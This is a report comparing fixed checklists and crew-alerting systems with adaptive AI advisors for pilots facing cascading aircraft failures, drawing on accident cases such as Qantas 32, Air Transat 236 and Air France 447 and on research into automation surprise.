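# Fixed Procedures or Adaptive AI Advisors for Operators Facing Cascading System Failures

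## How cockpit fault-management aids work

When equipment fails in flight, airline crews can use a book of checklists, screens that list failures as they occur, and, on many aircraft, a display of the steps to take. Engineers and pilots wrote and reviewed the contents of these aids before any crew used them. For decades, researchers have also built programs that diagnose a failure and compose advice for the specific case, and language models are the latest candidates for this role.

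Malfunctions are routine in airline flying. On about one in five ordinary flights, observers recorded a malfunction that threatened the crew's control of the flight path, according to industry figures in Chandra, Sparko and Kendra's *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (2023), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Malfunctions are harder to handle when they cascade, meaning that an initial fault disables or disturbs other systems and the crew sees the results more or less at once.

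### The crew's tasks after a failure

Fault management starts when the crew notices a failure. The FAA's rule on crew alerting uses "alert" for any cockpit indication meant to attract the crew's attention and identify an abnormal condition, and sorts alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories. Some failures trigger no alert. *Alerts and Cues for Specific Conditions* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2015) examines 23 failure conditions using the manuals of five aircraft types. One of these conditions, an electrical fire behind the cabin wall, gave the pilots no sign until smoke reached the cockpit or a flight attendant called.

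Next the crew has to find the primary fault, the failure that started the cascade, among messages mostly triggered by its consequences. They have to contain that fault, for example by closing a valve or shutting down an engine. Then they have to work out which functions the aircraft still has, and whether the planned route, airport and runway suit an aircraft in that condition, while someone keeps flying it throughout. *Airplane Capabilities*, a NASA paper by Mumaw, Feary and Fucke, puts dealing with immediate threats, such as a stall or a loss of cabin pressure, ahead of reconfiguring the systems and revising the flight plan.

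Cockpit displays help pilots far more at the start of this sequence than at the end. Reitsma, Fucke and colleagues, in *Taking a Closer Look at Flight Crew Handling of Complex Failures*, analysed ten incidents, interviewed five flight instructors, and concluded that planning the rest of the flight depends almost entirely on the pilots' own knowledge and reasoning. In the two incidents where several functions failed at once, indications covered 51 percent of the functions affected at the outset. For later effects, they covered 82 percent in the hydraulic incidents and 2 percent in the fuel incidents. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 needed 50 minutes to get a clear overview of what no longer worked. The researchers chose incidents with severe delayed effects, so these percentages do not represent the average failure.

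### How one fault becomes a list of messages

The Airbus A320 has three hydraulic systems. Berman and colleagues traced how a single leak triggers several messages when the most critical system, the green one, loses all its fluid in cruise. Once the reservoir holds less than 3.5 litres, an amber message reports the low level and shows the steps to take. Pressure then falls, which lights the master caution lamp and triggers another message. The power transfer unit, which lets one hydraulic system drive another, then fails and lights the lamp again.

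The crew completes a short procedure, but the hydraulic fluid does not come back. For the rest of the flight, the aircraft has no automatic braking and no thrust reverser on one engine, and it needs a longer distance to land. The landing gear has to drop by gravity and the crew cannot raise it again, so if the first approach fails, the aircraft has to fly on with its wheels down.

An electrical fault spreads further because so many systems draw on the same supply. Mumaw and colleagues simulated the loss of one AC bus, a distribution point for alternating current, which produced 14 messages. One of them, "AC BUS 1 OFF", identified the failed bus. Others concerned the autothrottle, two fuel pumps, the windshear and ground-proximity alerts, several sensor heaters and the automatic brakes. The fault also removed the lateral and vertical guidance the crew needed for its planned approach, which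 followed a path calculated on board, but there was no message about this loss. Completing every checklist restored only the autothrottle.

Display logic, a set of fixed rules in the warning computer, organizes such a list, which would otherwise grow in the order the sensors tripped. The A320 ranks failures by how badly each affects the flight, in an order Airbus set in advance, and in the hydraulic example it indents the secondary messages beneath the primary one. Other rules merge messages. An umbrella message covers several failures with a common cause, so "Engine Failure" replaces separate reports about that engine's generator, hydraulic pump and air supply. A collector message merges reports that share no cause, such as "DOORS" when more than one door is open.

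Some rules keep messages off the screen. Inhibition holds back a valid alert at a bad moment. During takeoff, for example, the A320 does not show the low hydraulic level alert from 80 knots until it reaches 1,500 feet. Suppression removes an alert when the data behind it are unreliable.

Designers needed such rules because the number of alerts grew. Randle, Larsen and Williams reported in *Some Human Factors Issues in the Development and Evaluation of Cockpit Alerting* (1980) that the Boeing 707 had 188 warning and caution alerts and the 747 had 455. Alerts now have to stay intelligible when several appear together, a requirement the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) repeats in its design guidance.

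The rules work only for connections that designers foresaw. A cargo fire that burns through wiring can trigger electrical, pneumatic and hydraulic messages. These may distract the crew from the fire, but some also need action, and Berman and colleagues concede that the best order of response may be unclear. Faulty sensors are another problem because a false reading passes into several systems at once. Chandra and colleagues note that the resulting cascade of indications can lead pilots to the wrong response. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended design standards for diagnostic tools that would make failure indications clearer and rank them better.

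### The handbook, ECAM and EICAS

Checklists begin with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers and pilots work out how a system can fail and what would restore or at least stabilise it. Burian (2006), in *Design Guidance for Emergency and Abnormal Checklists in Aviation*, describes how the results become steps and operating limits. In paper form, these make up the quick reference handbook, the crew's book of checklists for abnormal and emergency situations. Pilots have to recognise the condition, find the page and follow the branch that fits. Sometimes they also have to jump to another checklist or a performance table, or do sums in their heads. The paper handbook is most demanding in stressful situations, when pilots are least able to use it because stress weakens working memory and mental arithmetic.

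An electronic checklist, which shows the steps on a cockpit screen and tracks which are done, removes part of the search. On some aircraft, an alert brings up its own checklist or places it in a queue. Some checklists also sense the state of the aircraft's systems and so monitor their own completion (Mohrmann, 2026, *Solving the Brittleness Problem*). But a screen holds fewer lines than a page, so even a short paper checklist can run over several screens.

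Airbus combines alert and checklist in ECAM, the electronic centralised aircraft monitor. On the A320, the steps for the most serious failure appear first, and each disappears once the crew has done it. If a worse failure occurs partway through, its checklist replaces the current one, and the remaining steps return afterwards. A second screen shows a diagram of the affected system. A status page appears at the end. According to KLM UK Training's course material, one side of that page gives speed and altitude limits and changes to landing procedures, and the other lists the equipment lost because of the primary failure.

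Boeing's EICAS, the engine indicating and crew alerting system, reports failures, and a separate electronic checklist gives the steps for handling them. On the 777, EICAS groups messages by severity, with the newest at the top of each group. The pilot presses a button to bring up the checklist. If several alerts are active, a list of checklists appears, also grouped by severity, and the pilot chooses among them. Finished steps turn green and stay in view. Boeing crews therefore have to set much of the order of work themselves, whereas Airbus crews are given an order and have to judge whether it suits the situation.

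Neither design combines the checklists. Mumaw and colleagues reviewed recent cockpits from five manufacturers and found only a few checklists for combinations of failures. Crews do one checklist after another and must themselves reconcile the limits each one imposes. The number of possible combinations probably explains why so few have their own checklist. The 747's 455 alerts make 103,285 possible pairs and about 15.6 million triples. Most of these combinations would never occur, but no manufacturer could write and test a procedure for every one that might.

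Coverage, the share of situations that have an applicable written procedure, is therefore always incomplete. It also has gaps for single failures. For example, Berman and colleagues found no A320 procedure for a wing control surface that moves without command.

### Bounded aids and adaptive advisors

The handbook, ECAM and EICAS are all bounded procedural aids. These are checklists, or display logic that selects checklists, with every possible output written and reviewed before use. An adaptive advisor works out a diagnosis or recommendation for each case, so nobody can list all its outputs beforehand.

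A bounded aid has a finite list of outputs, always gives the same output for the same input, and covers only situations that the written procedures cover. A reviewer can inspect in advance what a crew will see during an event. An adaptive advisor has no finite list of outputs, so it can offer guidance for situations that no author foresaw, but that guidance may be wrong.

An aid can be repeatable without being bounded. A diagnostic program built on fixed rules may return the same answer every time for the same inputs and still produce combinations of statements that no reviewer has read. Even ECAM comes close to this in a large cascade, because reviewers have seen every message and checklist but are unlikely to have seen every sequence of them.

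| Aid | Outputs listed in advance | Same input, same output | Inspection before the event | Where coverage ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reference handbook | Yes | Yes, once the crew has picked the page | By reading | Conditions without a page |
| ECAM, or EICAS with an electronic checklist | Yes, message by message | Yes | By reading the messages, steps and ranking rules | Conditions without a message or a fitting checklist |
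| AI that only selects among approved procedures | The procedures, yes | Depends on the selector | Procedures by reading, selection by testing | At the approved set |
| Display that translates failures into capabilities | Single statements, but not every combination | Yes, if the translation rules are fixed | Rules by reading, combinations by testing | At the failures and functions its designers modelled |
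| Language model that composes advice | No | Not guaranteed | By testing on sample cases | No clear edge |

The capability display in the table is a prototype from Mumaw and colleagues. It shows what the aircraft can still do, without naming components. For the failed bus, it reduced the 14 messages to four affected areas: automatic flight, detection of outside hazards, ice protection, and access to certain approaches. It marked the planned approach as impossible and showed the others available for the same runway. When thunderstorms developed near the airport, the display linked them to the aircraft's weakened ice protection and windshear alerting. A checklist for the bus could not have included this link because checklists are written before the weather is known.

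An AI that only selects among approved procedures cannot invent a step, so the crew sees only reviewed text. It still has to make a diagnosis, however, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the crew gets a procedure for a different failure. It also cannot help with failures that no existing procedure covers. A patent application, *Systems and Methods for an Agnostic System Functional Status Determination* (2023), describes an aid that selects the best intervention for the current scenario and also modifies procedures to suit the context. Once a program can rewrite the steps, the earlier review no longer applies to them.

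More advanced systems reason about the fault from the outset. McCann, Spirkovska and Smith, in *Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work*, describe a caution and warning system for crewed spacecraft that uses automated diagnosis, guided troubleshooting and an assessment of each failure's consequences. *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft* describes NASA-based software for unmanned aircraft that adds contingency plans and forecasts of how a fault will develop. This software has to do more than advise because there is no pilot on board.

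### The question and the evidence for it

The question is which kind of aid leaves an operator better off in a cascade, for which tasks, and how much harm follows when the aid is wrong. Accident reports show the whole sequence of tasks under real danger, but they are uneven evidence. Chandra and colleagues examined five reports and found that they differ in completeness and that the number of alerts is hard to reconstruct where investigators did not record it. They also acknowledged that their own conclusions about the crews were partly speculative. Almost all the aids on airliners in service are bounded, so accidents can show where those aids fail but provide very little evidence of how an adaptive advisor would have performed.

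Simulator experiments can fill part of that gap, because researchers can give the same failure to crews with different aids, as in one comparison of four warning systems. However, the experimenters choose the failures, and pilots in a simulator expect trouble. Benchmarks, which run a language model through a fixed set of test scenarios, can measure how often it omits a step or breaks a safety rule, but they cannot show whether a pilot would have caught the error unless a crew takes part. Certification documents do not measure how much an aid helps, but they set out what a manufacturer must prove before it may fly, and so which of the four properties a regulator does not require.

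## Accidents in which crews worked through many failures by checklist

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 used ECAM to work through a long cascade of failures and landed safely. On US Airways 1549, Swissair 111 and Air Transat 236, the written procedure did not fit the emergency, each time for a different reason.

### Qantas Flight 32

An Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because a relief pilot and two check captains had joined the captain and first officer. As the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet, the pilots heard two bangs. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), traces the bangs to an oil pipe in engine 2, the inner engine on the left wing. The pipe's wall was too thin, and the pipe cracked. The leaking oil caught fire, and a turbine disc came loose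 from its shaft, sped up and burst.

Fragments punctured the left wing and its fuel tanks and damaged about 650 wires. The wires ran in two bundles, one along the front of the wing and one beneath the fuselage. The second bundle held backup wiring for some of the systems in the first, so some systems lost both their main and backup wiring.

The first ECAM message was an overheat warning for the turbine in engine 2. The procedure was to reduce the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During that wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message came back and the 30 seconds started again. The crew decided to shut the engine down. They tried twice to fire each of its two extinguisher bottles but never got the confirmation they expected.

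By then ECAM was showing many other messages. The pilots later recalled 17 kinds, including low pressure in one hydraulic system, pump errors in another, failed electrical buses, inoperative slats, brake faults and a fault in the fuel-dumping system. Several kinds covered more than one message. Investigators had to reconstruct the order in which the crew dealt with the messages because the cockpit voice recorder held only two hours and had recorded over the start of the emergency during the long wait on the ground after landing.

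The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew chose to circle near Singapore while they worked down the list. They told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes. The captain flew on autopilot and the first officer handled ECAM.

About nine minutes after the first message, the pilots saw that a procedure for the yellow hydraulic system was coming up. This made them doubt ECAM, because the burst had hit the left side and the two engines on the right power the yellow system. They checked the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed them, decided that ECAM was probably working, and carried out the procedure. Airbus later told ATSB that every message had matched a real condition of the aircraft. The fixed logic was right in this case, and a sensible inference from the visible damage would have misled the crew.

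The crew had more trouble with the fuel procedures. Some reappeared after the crew had completed them, because one step reset the computer that measures fuel. Meanwhile, the relief pilot had gone into the cabin, where a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out that the tail-fin camera showed fuel streaming from the left wing. At one point the crew kept the fuel page open for eight minutes. They decided not to transfer any more fuel between tanks because they did not know which parts of the fuel system were intact.

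The crew's decision not to transfer fuel seems to have done little harm. In April 2011 Airbus tested a range of fuel imbalances in a simulator, with one of the pilots from the flight taking part, and the aircraft stayed controllable in all of them. Airbus did not test in that session how transferring fuel would have affected an aircraft with a punctured tank.

The ATSB reports that the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. In its timeline, the message queue was empty after 36 minutes. The crew then spent seven minutes reading the status page and started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity, hoping to ease the electrical faults. For almost another half hour, they went through the system pages to find out what the burst had damaged and what still worked. By their own account, they had only begun to understand its effect on the aircraft at the end of this search,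 about 73 minutes after the first message. Reitsma and colleagues wrote that the crew had a clear overview earlier, after 50 minutes.

The checklists did not cover everything the crew needed. Pilots cannot see an A380's control surfaces from the cockpit, so the captain disconnected the autopilot and moved the controls while the crew watched the deflections on the flight control display. They repeated such checks each time they changed the aircraft's configuration for landing. One ECAM message also indicated that the aircraft had lost its flight envelope protections, which guard against a stall, when it had lost only the one that automatically sets maximum thrust.

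The landing distance came from a separate application. The pilots entered the maximum landing weight and nine failed systems, and got "no result" because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. They then entered the true weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the application showed that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. The heavier weight gave a shorter distance because the application applied its safety margin only once above the maximum landing weight. At or below that weight, it applied the margin nine times, once for each failed system. Airbus later calculated that full braking would have left 1,700 metres. Repeating a margin that was reasonable for one failure had ruled out a runway that was long enough, and Airbus has since changed the method.

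The aircraft touched down an hour and three quarters after the first message and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. The captain had not used full braking throughout. Nobody on board reported an injury.

The ATSB credited the crew's teamwork. It judged that without the three extra pilots, the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way, but might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks. This is expert judgement that nobody tested. The flight is still good evidence that a bounded aid can help a crew handle damage far beyond what its designers anticipated, provided that the aircraft stays controllable and there is time. The damage exceeded what the regulators' published model for a burst engine predicted.

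### Three procedures that did not fit

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the aircraft climbed no higher than about 3,060 feet. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, took over the controls and asked for the checklist for loss of thrust in both engines. The first officer began the first of its three parts. Both pilots realised they were below the best airspeed for restarting the engines and too low to reach it by diving.

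The crew never finished the checklist. The captain ditched the aircraft in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board got out. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* counts the crew's decision-making among the reasons the accident was survivable. The auxiliary power unit was more important than its place in the checklist suggests. The NTSB found that it kept a main source of electricity running, which kept the flight controls in the mode that protects against a stall. The captain had difficulty holding his intended airspeed on the final approach, and the aircraft came down with its nose high.

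The checklist suited a failure at cruising altitude, where a crew has time to try several restarts. Afterwards the NTSB recommended that manufacturers write one for the loss of both engines at low altitude. It also asked for checklist design guidelines covering the order of critical steps, the time a checklist takes, and exits that keep a crew from getting stuck in the wrong part. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014) examined 11 airline checklists for the loss of both engines, on five aircraft types. None had an exit for a crew close to the ground, and four ended on the assumption that at least one engine had restarted.

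In September 1998, the crew of Swissair Flight 111, an MD-11, noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit, and about 20 minutes later the aircraft crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* reports a Transportation Safety Board of Canada estimate that the smoke and fire checklists the crew used could have taken 30 minutes or more. By that estimate, the crew had no chance of completing the checklists as written. A shorter checklist might not have saved the flight either, since 20 minutes may not have been enough to land by any procedure. Burian recommends placing the emergency landing instruction early in a fire checklist, so that the descent starts before smoke disables the crew or they lose control.

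On 24 August 2001, the crew of Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon, treated a fuel leak in the right engine as a fuel imbalance. According to Burian's account, which draws on the Portuguese investigation, the crew noticed odd oil readings on the right engine at about 05:03 UTC, all still within limits. Half an hour later, ECAM showed a fuel imbalance. The pilots saw on the fuel page that the right wing held less fuel than the left, and carried out the imbalance procedure from memory. Such a procedure evens out the tanks by drawing fuel from the fuller side. If the other side is leaking, the procedure can send that fuel to the leak.

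The written version opens with a caution against using it when the crew suspects a leak. Reading it might not have helped, since the investigators thought the crew could have had no reason to suspect one. The odd readings concerned oil and seemed unrelated to fuel. Twelve minutes after the imbalance message, the crew learned that they could not reach Lisbon and turned towards the Azores. They discussed a possible leak but never opened the fuel leak checklist in their handbook, which no alert brings up. They kept believing that a computer was wrong until after the right engine stopped. At 06:45 they landed in the Azores with no engines running.

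### What checklist writers expect and what crews do

NASA's research on emergency checklists suggests that these flights had common problems. For *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, researchers interviewed more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies, abnormal situations or accidents. They also watched a similar number of pilots in simulator training and analysed checklists from over 30 manufacturers and airlines. Burian concluded that writers design checklists around expectations that they often do not state and that real emergencies often do not meet.

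| What writers expect | A case in which it did not hold |
|---|---|
| A checklist exists for the situation | In March 2000 a damaged vane on a Boeing 737-700 gave the two pilots different airspeeds and altitudes, and the captain found no checklist for it |
| The crew will choose the right one | In simulators, crews with a failed engine often did the checklist for low oil pressure |
| The crew can find it | On Saudi Arabian Airlines Flight 163 in 1980, the crew searched for several minutes in the wrong section of the handbook for the cargo fire checklist; all 301 people on board died |
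| There is time to do every step | After Aloha Airlines Flight 243 lost 18 feet of fuselage in 1988, its crew did all or much of 17 checklists in 13 minutes, mostly from memory |
| Pilots can calculate under stress | Crews struggled to multiply landing distances by factors from 1.1 to 1.725, and some instructors told them just to double the distance |
| The steps will fix or stabilise the problem | On Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000, the crew completed every relevant checklist and still had trouble with the horizontal stabiliser |

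Burian's 2014 review of handbooks for five aircraft types shows that pilots must rely on memory to find some checklists. Each handbook contained between 162 and 383 checklists, of which 35 to 76 had no alert to prompt their use, so pilots had to remember that the checklist existed and what it was called. Fuel leak checklists were in this group on all five aircraft types. Crews also had to find their way through a checklist once they had located it. One checklist for the loss of both engines could require eight jumps, within the checklist or out of it, even if the crew tried each restart method only once.

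Some gaps were deliberate. None of the 11 handbooks had a checklist for the loss of all hydraulic systems, probably because designers had rated it "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. A burst engine had caused that loss on United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. Other gaps look like oversights. Burian found 15 alerted checklists that could come up during a fuel leak on the A320 and the CRJ700, a regional jet. For eight of them, at least one airline's version mentioned a possible leak, while another airline's version for the same aircraft did not.

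The same research also describes cases in which going outside the checklist made matters worse. In 1996, an air conditioning unit tripped off on a Boeing 727. The flight engineer did not consult the checklist, which required him to close a valve, and he opened it instead. The cabin rapidly lost pressure, and he, the captain and a flight attendant briefly lost consciousness. On the Alaska Airlines flight, the crew kept troubleshooting after finishing the checklists, which apparently made the aircraft harder to control, and it crashed. An inadequate procedure is therefore a poor reason to rely on improvised advice unless that advice is based on better information than the crew had.

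### What an adaptive advisor could have known

Accident reports offer no comparison group because no other crew met the same faults with a different aid. Airbus's simulator session after Qantas 32 does not supply one either. It simulated the failure of whole systems, whereas the engine burst had cut particular wires, so the ECAM messages may have been different. Airbus also did not design the session to study how a crew responds to those messages. Successes are under-reported too, because there is usually no accident to investigate when the checklist works and the aircraft lands normally. Nobody can therefore calculate from these reports how often procedures fail.

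The accident reports record much of what the instruments showed and what the crew had to find out in other ways. For each way a procedure failed, one can therefore ask whether an adaptive advisor would have had the information to do better.

| How the procedure failed | Example | Facts already on board | Facts missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | US Airways 1549 | Altitude, airspeed, thrust, position | Whether either engine could restart |
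| Wrong entry point | Air Transat 236 | Fuel remaining, fuel the flight plan predicted | The leak itself, which no sensor detects |
| Too little time | Swissair 111 | Position, length of the checklists | Where the fire was and how fast it would grow |
| Conflict between procedures | Qantas 32 | Faults reported by each system | Which tanks and pipes were intact |

The crew of US Airways 1549 had no checklist that fit their situation, though the facts needed to choose a better procedure were on their instruments. An adaptive advisor could have used those facts, but so could a fixed rule that brings up a short ditching checklist below a certain altitude, with text that pilots had reviewed in advance. An advisor might also have estimated which runways were within gliding range. The crew decided well without one, and the NTSB found that ditching offered the best chance of survival.

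The 737-700 with the damaged vane is a stronger case for an adaptive advisor. One bad source had corrupted several displays, and the handbook described nothing like the resulting pattern. The captain's altimeter lagged behind the first officer's, and their wind arrows pointed in nearly opposite directions. A program that compared all the readings might have identified the reliable side. But its input would have included corrupted data, and if it had picked the wrong side, its advice could have been worse than none. Blocked airspeed probes created a similar problem on Air France 447.

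The Air Transat 236 crew started with the wrong procedure, and theirs is the strongest of these cases for a diagnostic aid. Burian lists an unexpected gap between measured and predicted fuel among the usual signs of a leak, and a program can monitor that gap throughout a flight. It could have warned of a possible leak when the imbalance appeared, before the crew acted. Here too, a fixed alert might have been enough. Designers could have foreseen the situation, since the Portuguese investigators counted at least 25 other in-flight fuel leaks in the previous ten years.

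It is less clear whether the crew would have listened. They saw correct fuel readings and attributed them to a computer error. They might also have disbelieved an advisor that relied on the same gauges, unless it could show them separate evidence.

The first sign of fire on Swissair 111 was a smell, so the pilots would have had to tell an AI advisor about it. The advisor could then have compared the time needed to complete the checklists with the flying time to the nearest suitable runway, and urged the crew to land first. It could not have predicted how much time the crew had before the fire made landing impossible. Advice to land early does not require that prediction, so an ordinary checklist can include it.

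Burian points out that pilots consider a written exit when they come to it, may rightly decide to continue, and then forget it later when it has become the right choice. A program does have one advantage here, because it can keep checking altitude and remaining time and raise the question again. Fixed display logic could do that for limits set in advance. An adaptive advisor could also factor in the weather, the damage and nearby airports.

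Some procedures conflict with each other on paper, before a flight begins. At the time of the Air Transat flight, the A330 handbook had a caution against using the low-fuel procedure for the right wing if the crew suspected a leak. ECAM's version lacked that caution, and following its steps opened the connection between the two wings' fuel supplies. In Burian's sample, two of the three A320 handbooks had about ten checklists that crews were to use in place of ECAM's, and only four were common to both. An AI program could help find such contradictions by comparing the texts before flight. Engineers would then correct them, and the crew would still be using a bounded aid.

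On Qantas 32, ECAM's fuel steps were valid responses to the reported faults, but they did not account for holes in the wing. The crew's most useful evidence was the sight of the leak from the cabin and on the tail camera. An advisor without those views would have had little reason to reject the fuel transfers. Some of the aircraft's data were also wrong. Airbus found that the monitoring system had registered a generator switch as closed when it had physically opened, and this error prevented the recovery of an electrical bus. An advisor that relied on this reading would have started with a wrong diagnosis of the electrical fault.

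An adaptive advisor would have been more useful after the crew had finished the checklists. They spent nearly half an hour piecing together the aircraft's condition from separate pages, then had to work around a landing calculation that did not work when they entered nine failures together. Much of the information was already in the aircraft's computers. A program could have used it to list the remaining functions and calculate a landing distance far sooner, leaving the pilots to confirm by hand that the aircraft still responded to its controls.

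## Automation surprise in accident reports and pilot surveys

The pilots of Qantas 32 stopped to check whether ECAM had failed when it displayed a procedure for the hydraulic system on the undamaged side of the aircraft. The procedure was correct, but the screen did not show the reason for it. Researchers call this an automation surprise, an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. The Qantas crew had plenty of time to resolve theirs, but the crews of Air France 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had only minutes to resolve theirs, and everyone on board those three flights died.

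### How surprises arise

In their 1997 handbook chapter "Automation Surprises", Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings traced these surprises to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is doing and what it is really doing. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) lists three conditions from this line of research that open such a gap: the automation acts without a command immediately beforehand, the user has an incomplete idea of how it works, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The crew usually discovers the gap only when the aircraft behaves oddly.

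Hidden modes can produce all of these conditions. A mode is a setting that determines what the autopilot does, such as hold an altitude or follow a stored route. The same pilot action can have different results in different modes. One pilot described entering a new approach into the flight computer while already flying an approach. If the autopilot is following the stored route, the aircraft may turn back towards the start of the new approach. The pilot knew why this happened but was still briefly surprised.

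Researchers disagree about why automation surprises pilots. In Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, operators come to trust automation that has worked well for a long time, so they become complacent and check it less. They then show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it against other evidence. The remedy in this model is to make operators less prone to both complacency and automation bias. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's 2016 sense-making model, pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation and are surprised when the data no longer fit. They then have to rebuild that understanding, sometimes from conflicting indications. This model implies that training should include ambiguous scenarios. De Boer and Dekker add that designers should examine the system's complexity before looking for faults in the pilot.

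De Boer and Dekker compared the models using a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, with a median of 7,500 flying hours. The survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 reported an event. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated from the same survey that a pilot experiences such an event about three times a year. In 90 percent of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one case led to damage. A pilot could expect an event serious enough to report about once every three years.

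De Boer and Dekker found that the answers fitted the sense-making model better on three points. Fifty-nine percent of the pilots reported no change in their trust in the automation, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's model suggests that even one contradiction can reduce it considerably. In 89 percent of cases, the pilots had noticed the problem themselves, without an alert or a colleague's help. They also seldom blamed excessive trust or poor awareness of the situation.

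This only weakly supports one model over the other. Pilots can report only the surprises that somebody noticed, so the survey would have missed any undetected lapse of attention. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reporting, including the possibility that pilots prefer to remember solving a problem themselves.

In 63 percent of the events, pilots gave a system malfunction as a cause. Because aircraft systems are so reliable, De Boer and Dekker reinterpret these answers as misunderstandings of automation that was working as designed. That is plausible, but nobody checked the aircraft. Their figure of 12 percent for excessive trust is a share of the 315 reasons pilots gave, and is equivalent to 21 percent of the 180 events. If their 19 percent for lack of knowledge is a share of events, as the 63 percent is, pilots cited the two causes about equally often.

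The survey is better evidence than the accident reports of how often automation surprises happen and how severe they are. Surprises are common on ordinary flights, but crews nearly always recover, so few lead to accidents.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what followed almost second by second. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control. The flight control computers switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle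 and loses lift.

The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The recordings end four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The original fault, false speed readings, lasted only 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right. When the BEA simulated the first 50 seconds or so without the copilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left but hardly changed altitude.

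Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. The BEA describes both, attributing the copilot's abrupt first movements partly to startle and the crew's later confusion to indications they could not fit together.

ECAM displayed the consequences of the fault, including the loss of automatic systems and the change of flight control mode. No message showed that the computers had rejected the airspeed readings, even though the check that triggered the mode change is designed to detect several blocked probes. The screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. It had room for seven lines, and its contents changed quickly as new messages took priority.

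Within about ten seconds, both pilots had remarked that something was wrong with the speeds. A written procedure for unreliable airspeed gave the pitch and thrust that would keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading, but neither pilot called for it. They had practised it in a simulator, but in a scenario set shortly after takeoff and apparently without ECAM messages, so the real event looked quite different. The second copilot read out some of the messages in no clear order and switched the other pilot's display to a different source of air data. The switch kept a false speed on that display for longer, because the original source was about to recover.

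The crew also had misleading guidance in front of them. The flight director is a pair of bars on the main flight display that show the pilot how to steer. The bars vanished when the airspeeds disagreed and returned by themselves when two of them seemed to agree, even though two readings can agree because both are wrong. The autopilot and automatic thrust, by contrast, would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. The BEA worked out when the bars were visible and which vertical target they were following:

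| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Vertical target of the flight director |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Hold the cruise altitude |
| 12–16 | Return to the cruise altitude |
| 21–31 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 37–38 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 42–95 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 167–173 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 232–233 | Not recorded |

The target of 6,000 feet a minute matched the climb rate the copilot's inputs had already produced. Only a line of mode labels showed that the target had changed, and neither pilot mentioned the change. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The bars had reappeared just before the warning, with a slight nose-up command when the aircraft needed to descend, and were visible for nearly all of it. The BEA thought it likely that the bars influenced the copilot and made the warning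 less believable. The copilot never explained what he was trying to do, so this is an inference.

The stall warning then became misleading too. It depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the computers discard that angle when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. In the stall, the measured speeds dropped below this limit and the warning stopped at about the moment the captain returned to the cockpit. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped. To a pilot relying on the warning, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall and pulling up to end it. The BEA considered it doubtless too late to regain control by then, so the 60-knot rule probably did not determine the outcome.

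The BEA compared reports from 17 similar events and found that other crews also rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure and that many thought the stall warning made no sense. But none of those flights strayed far from its path, so failing to use the procedure does not by itself explain the crash. The BEA concluded that designers expect a crew to control the aircraft first and then find "the correct entry in the dictionary of procedures". A crew that no longer understands what is happening may be unable to do either.

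### The two 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that moved a surface on the tail to bring the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

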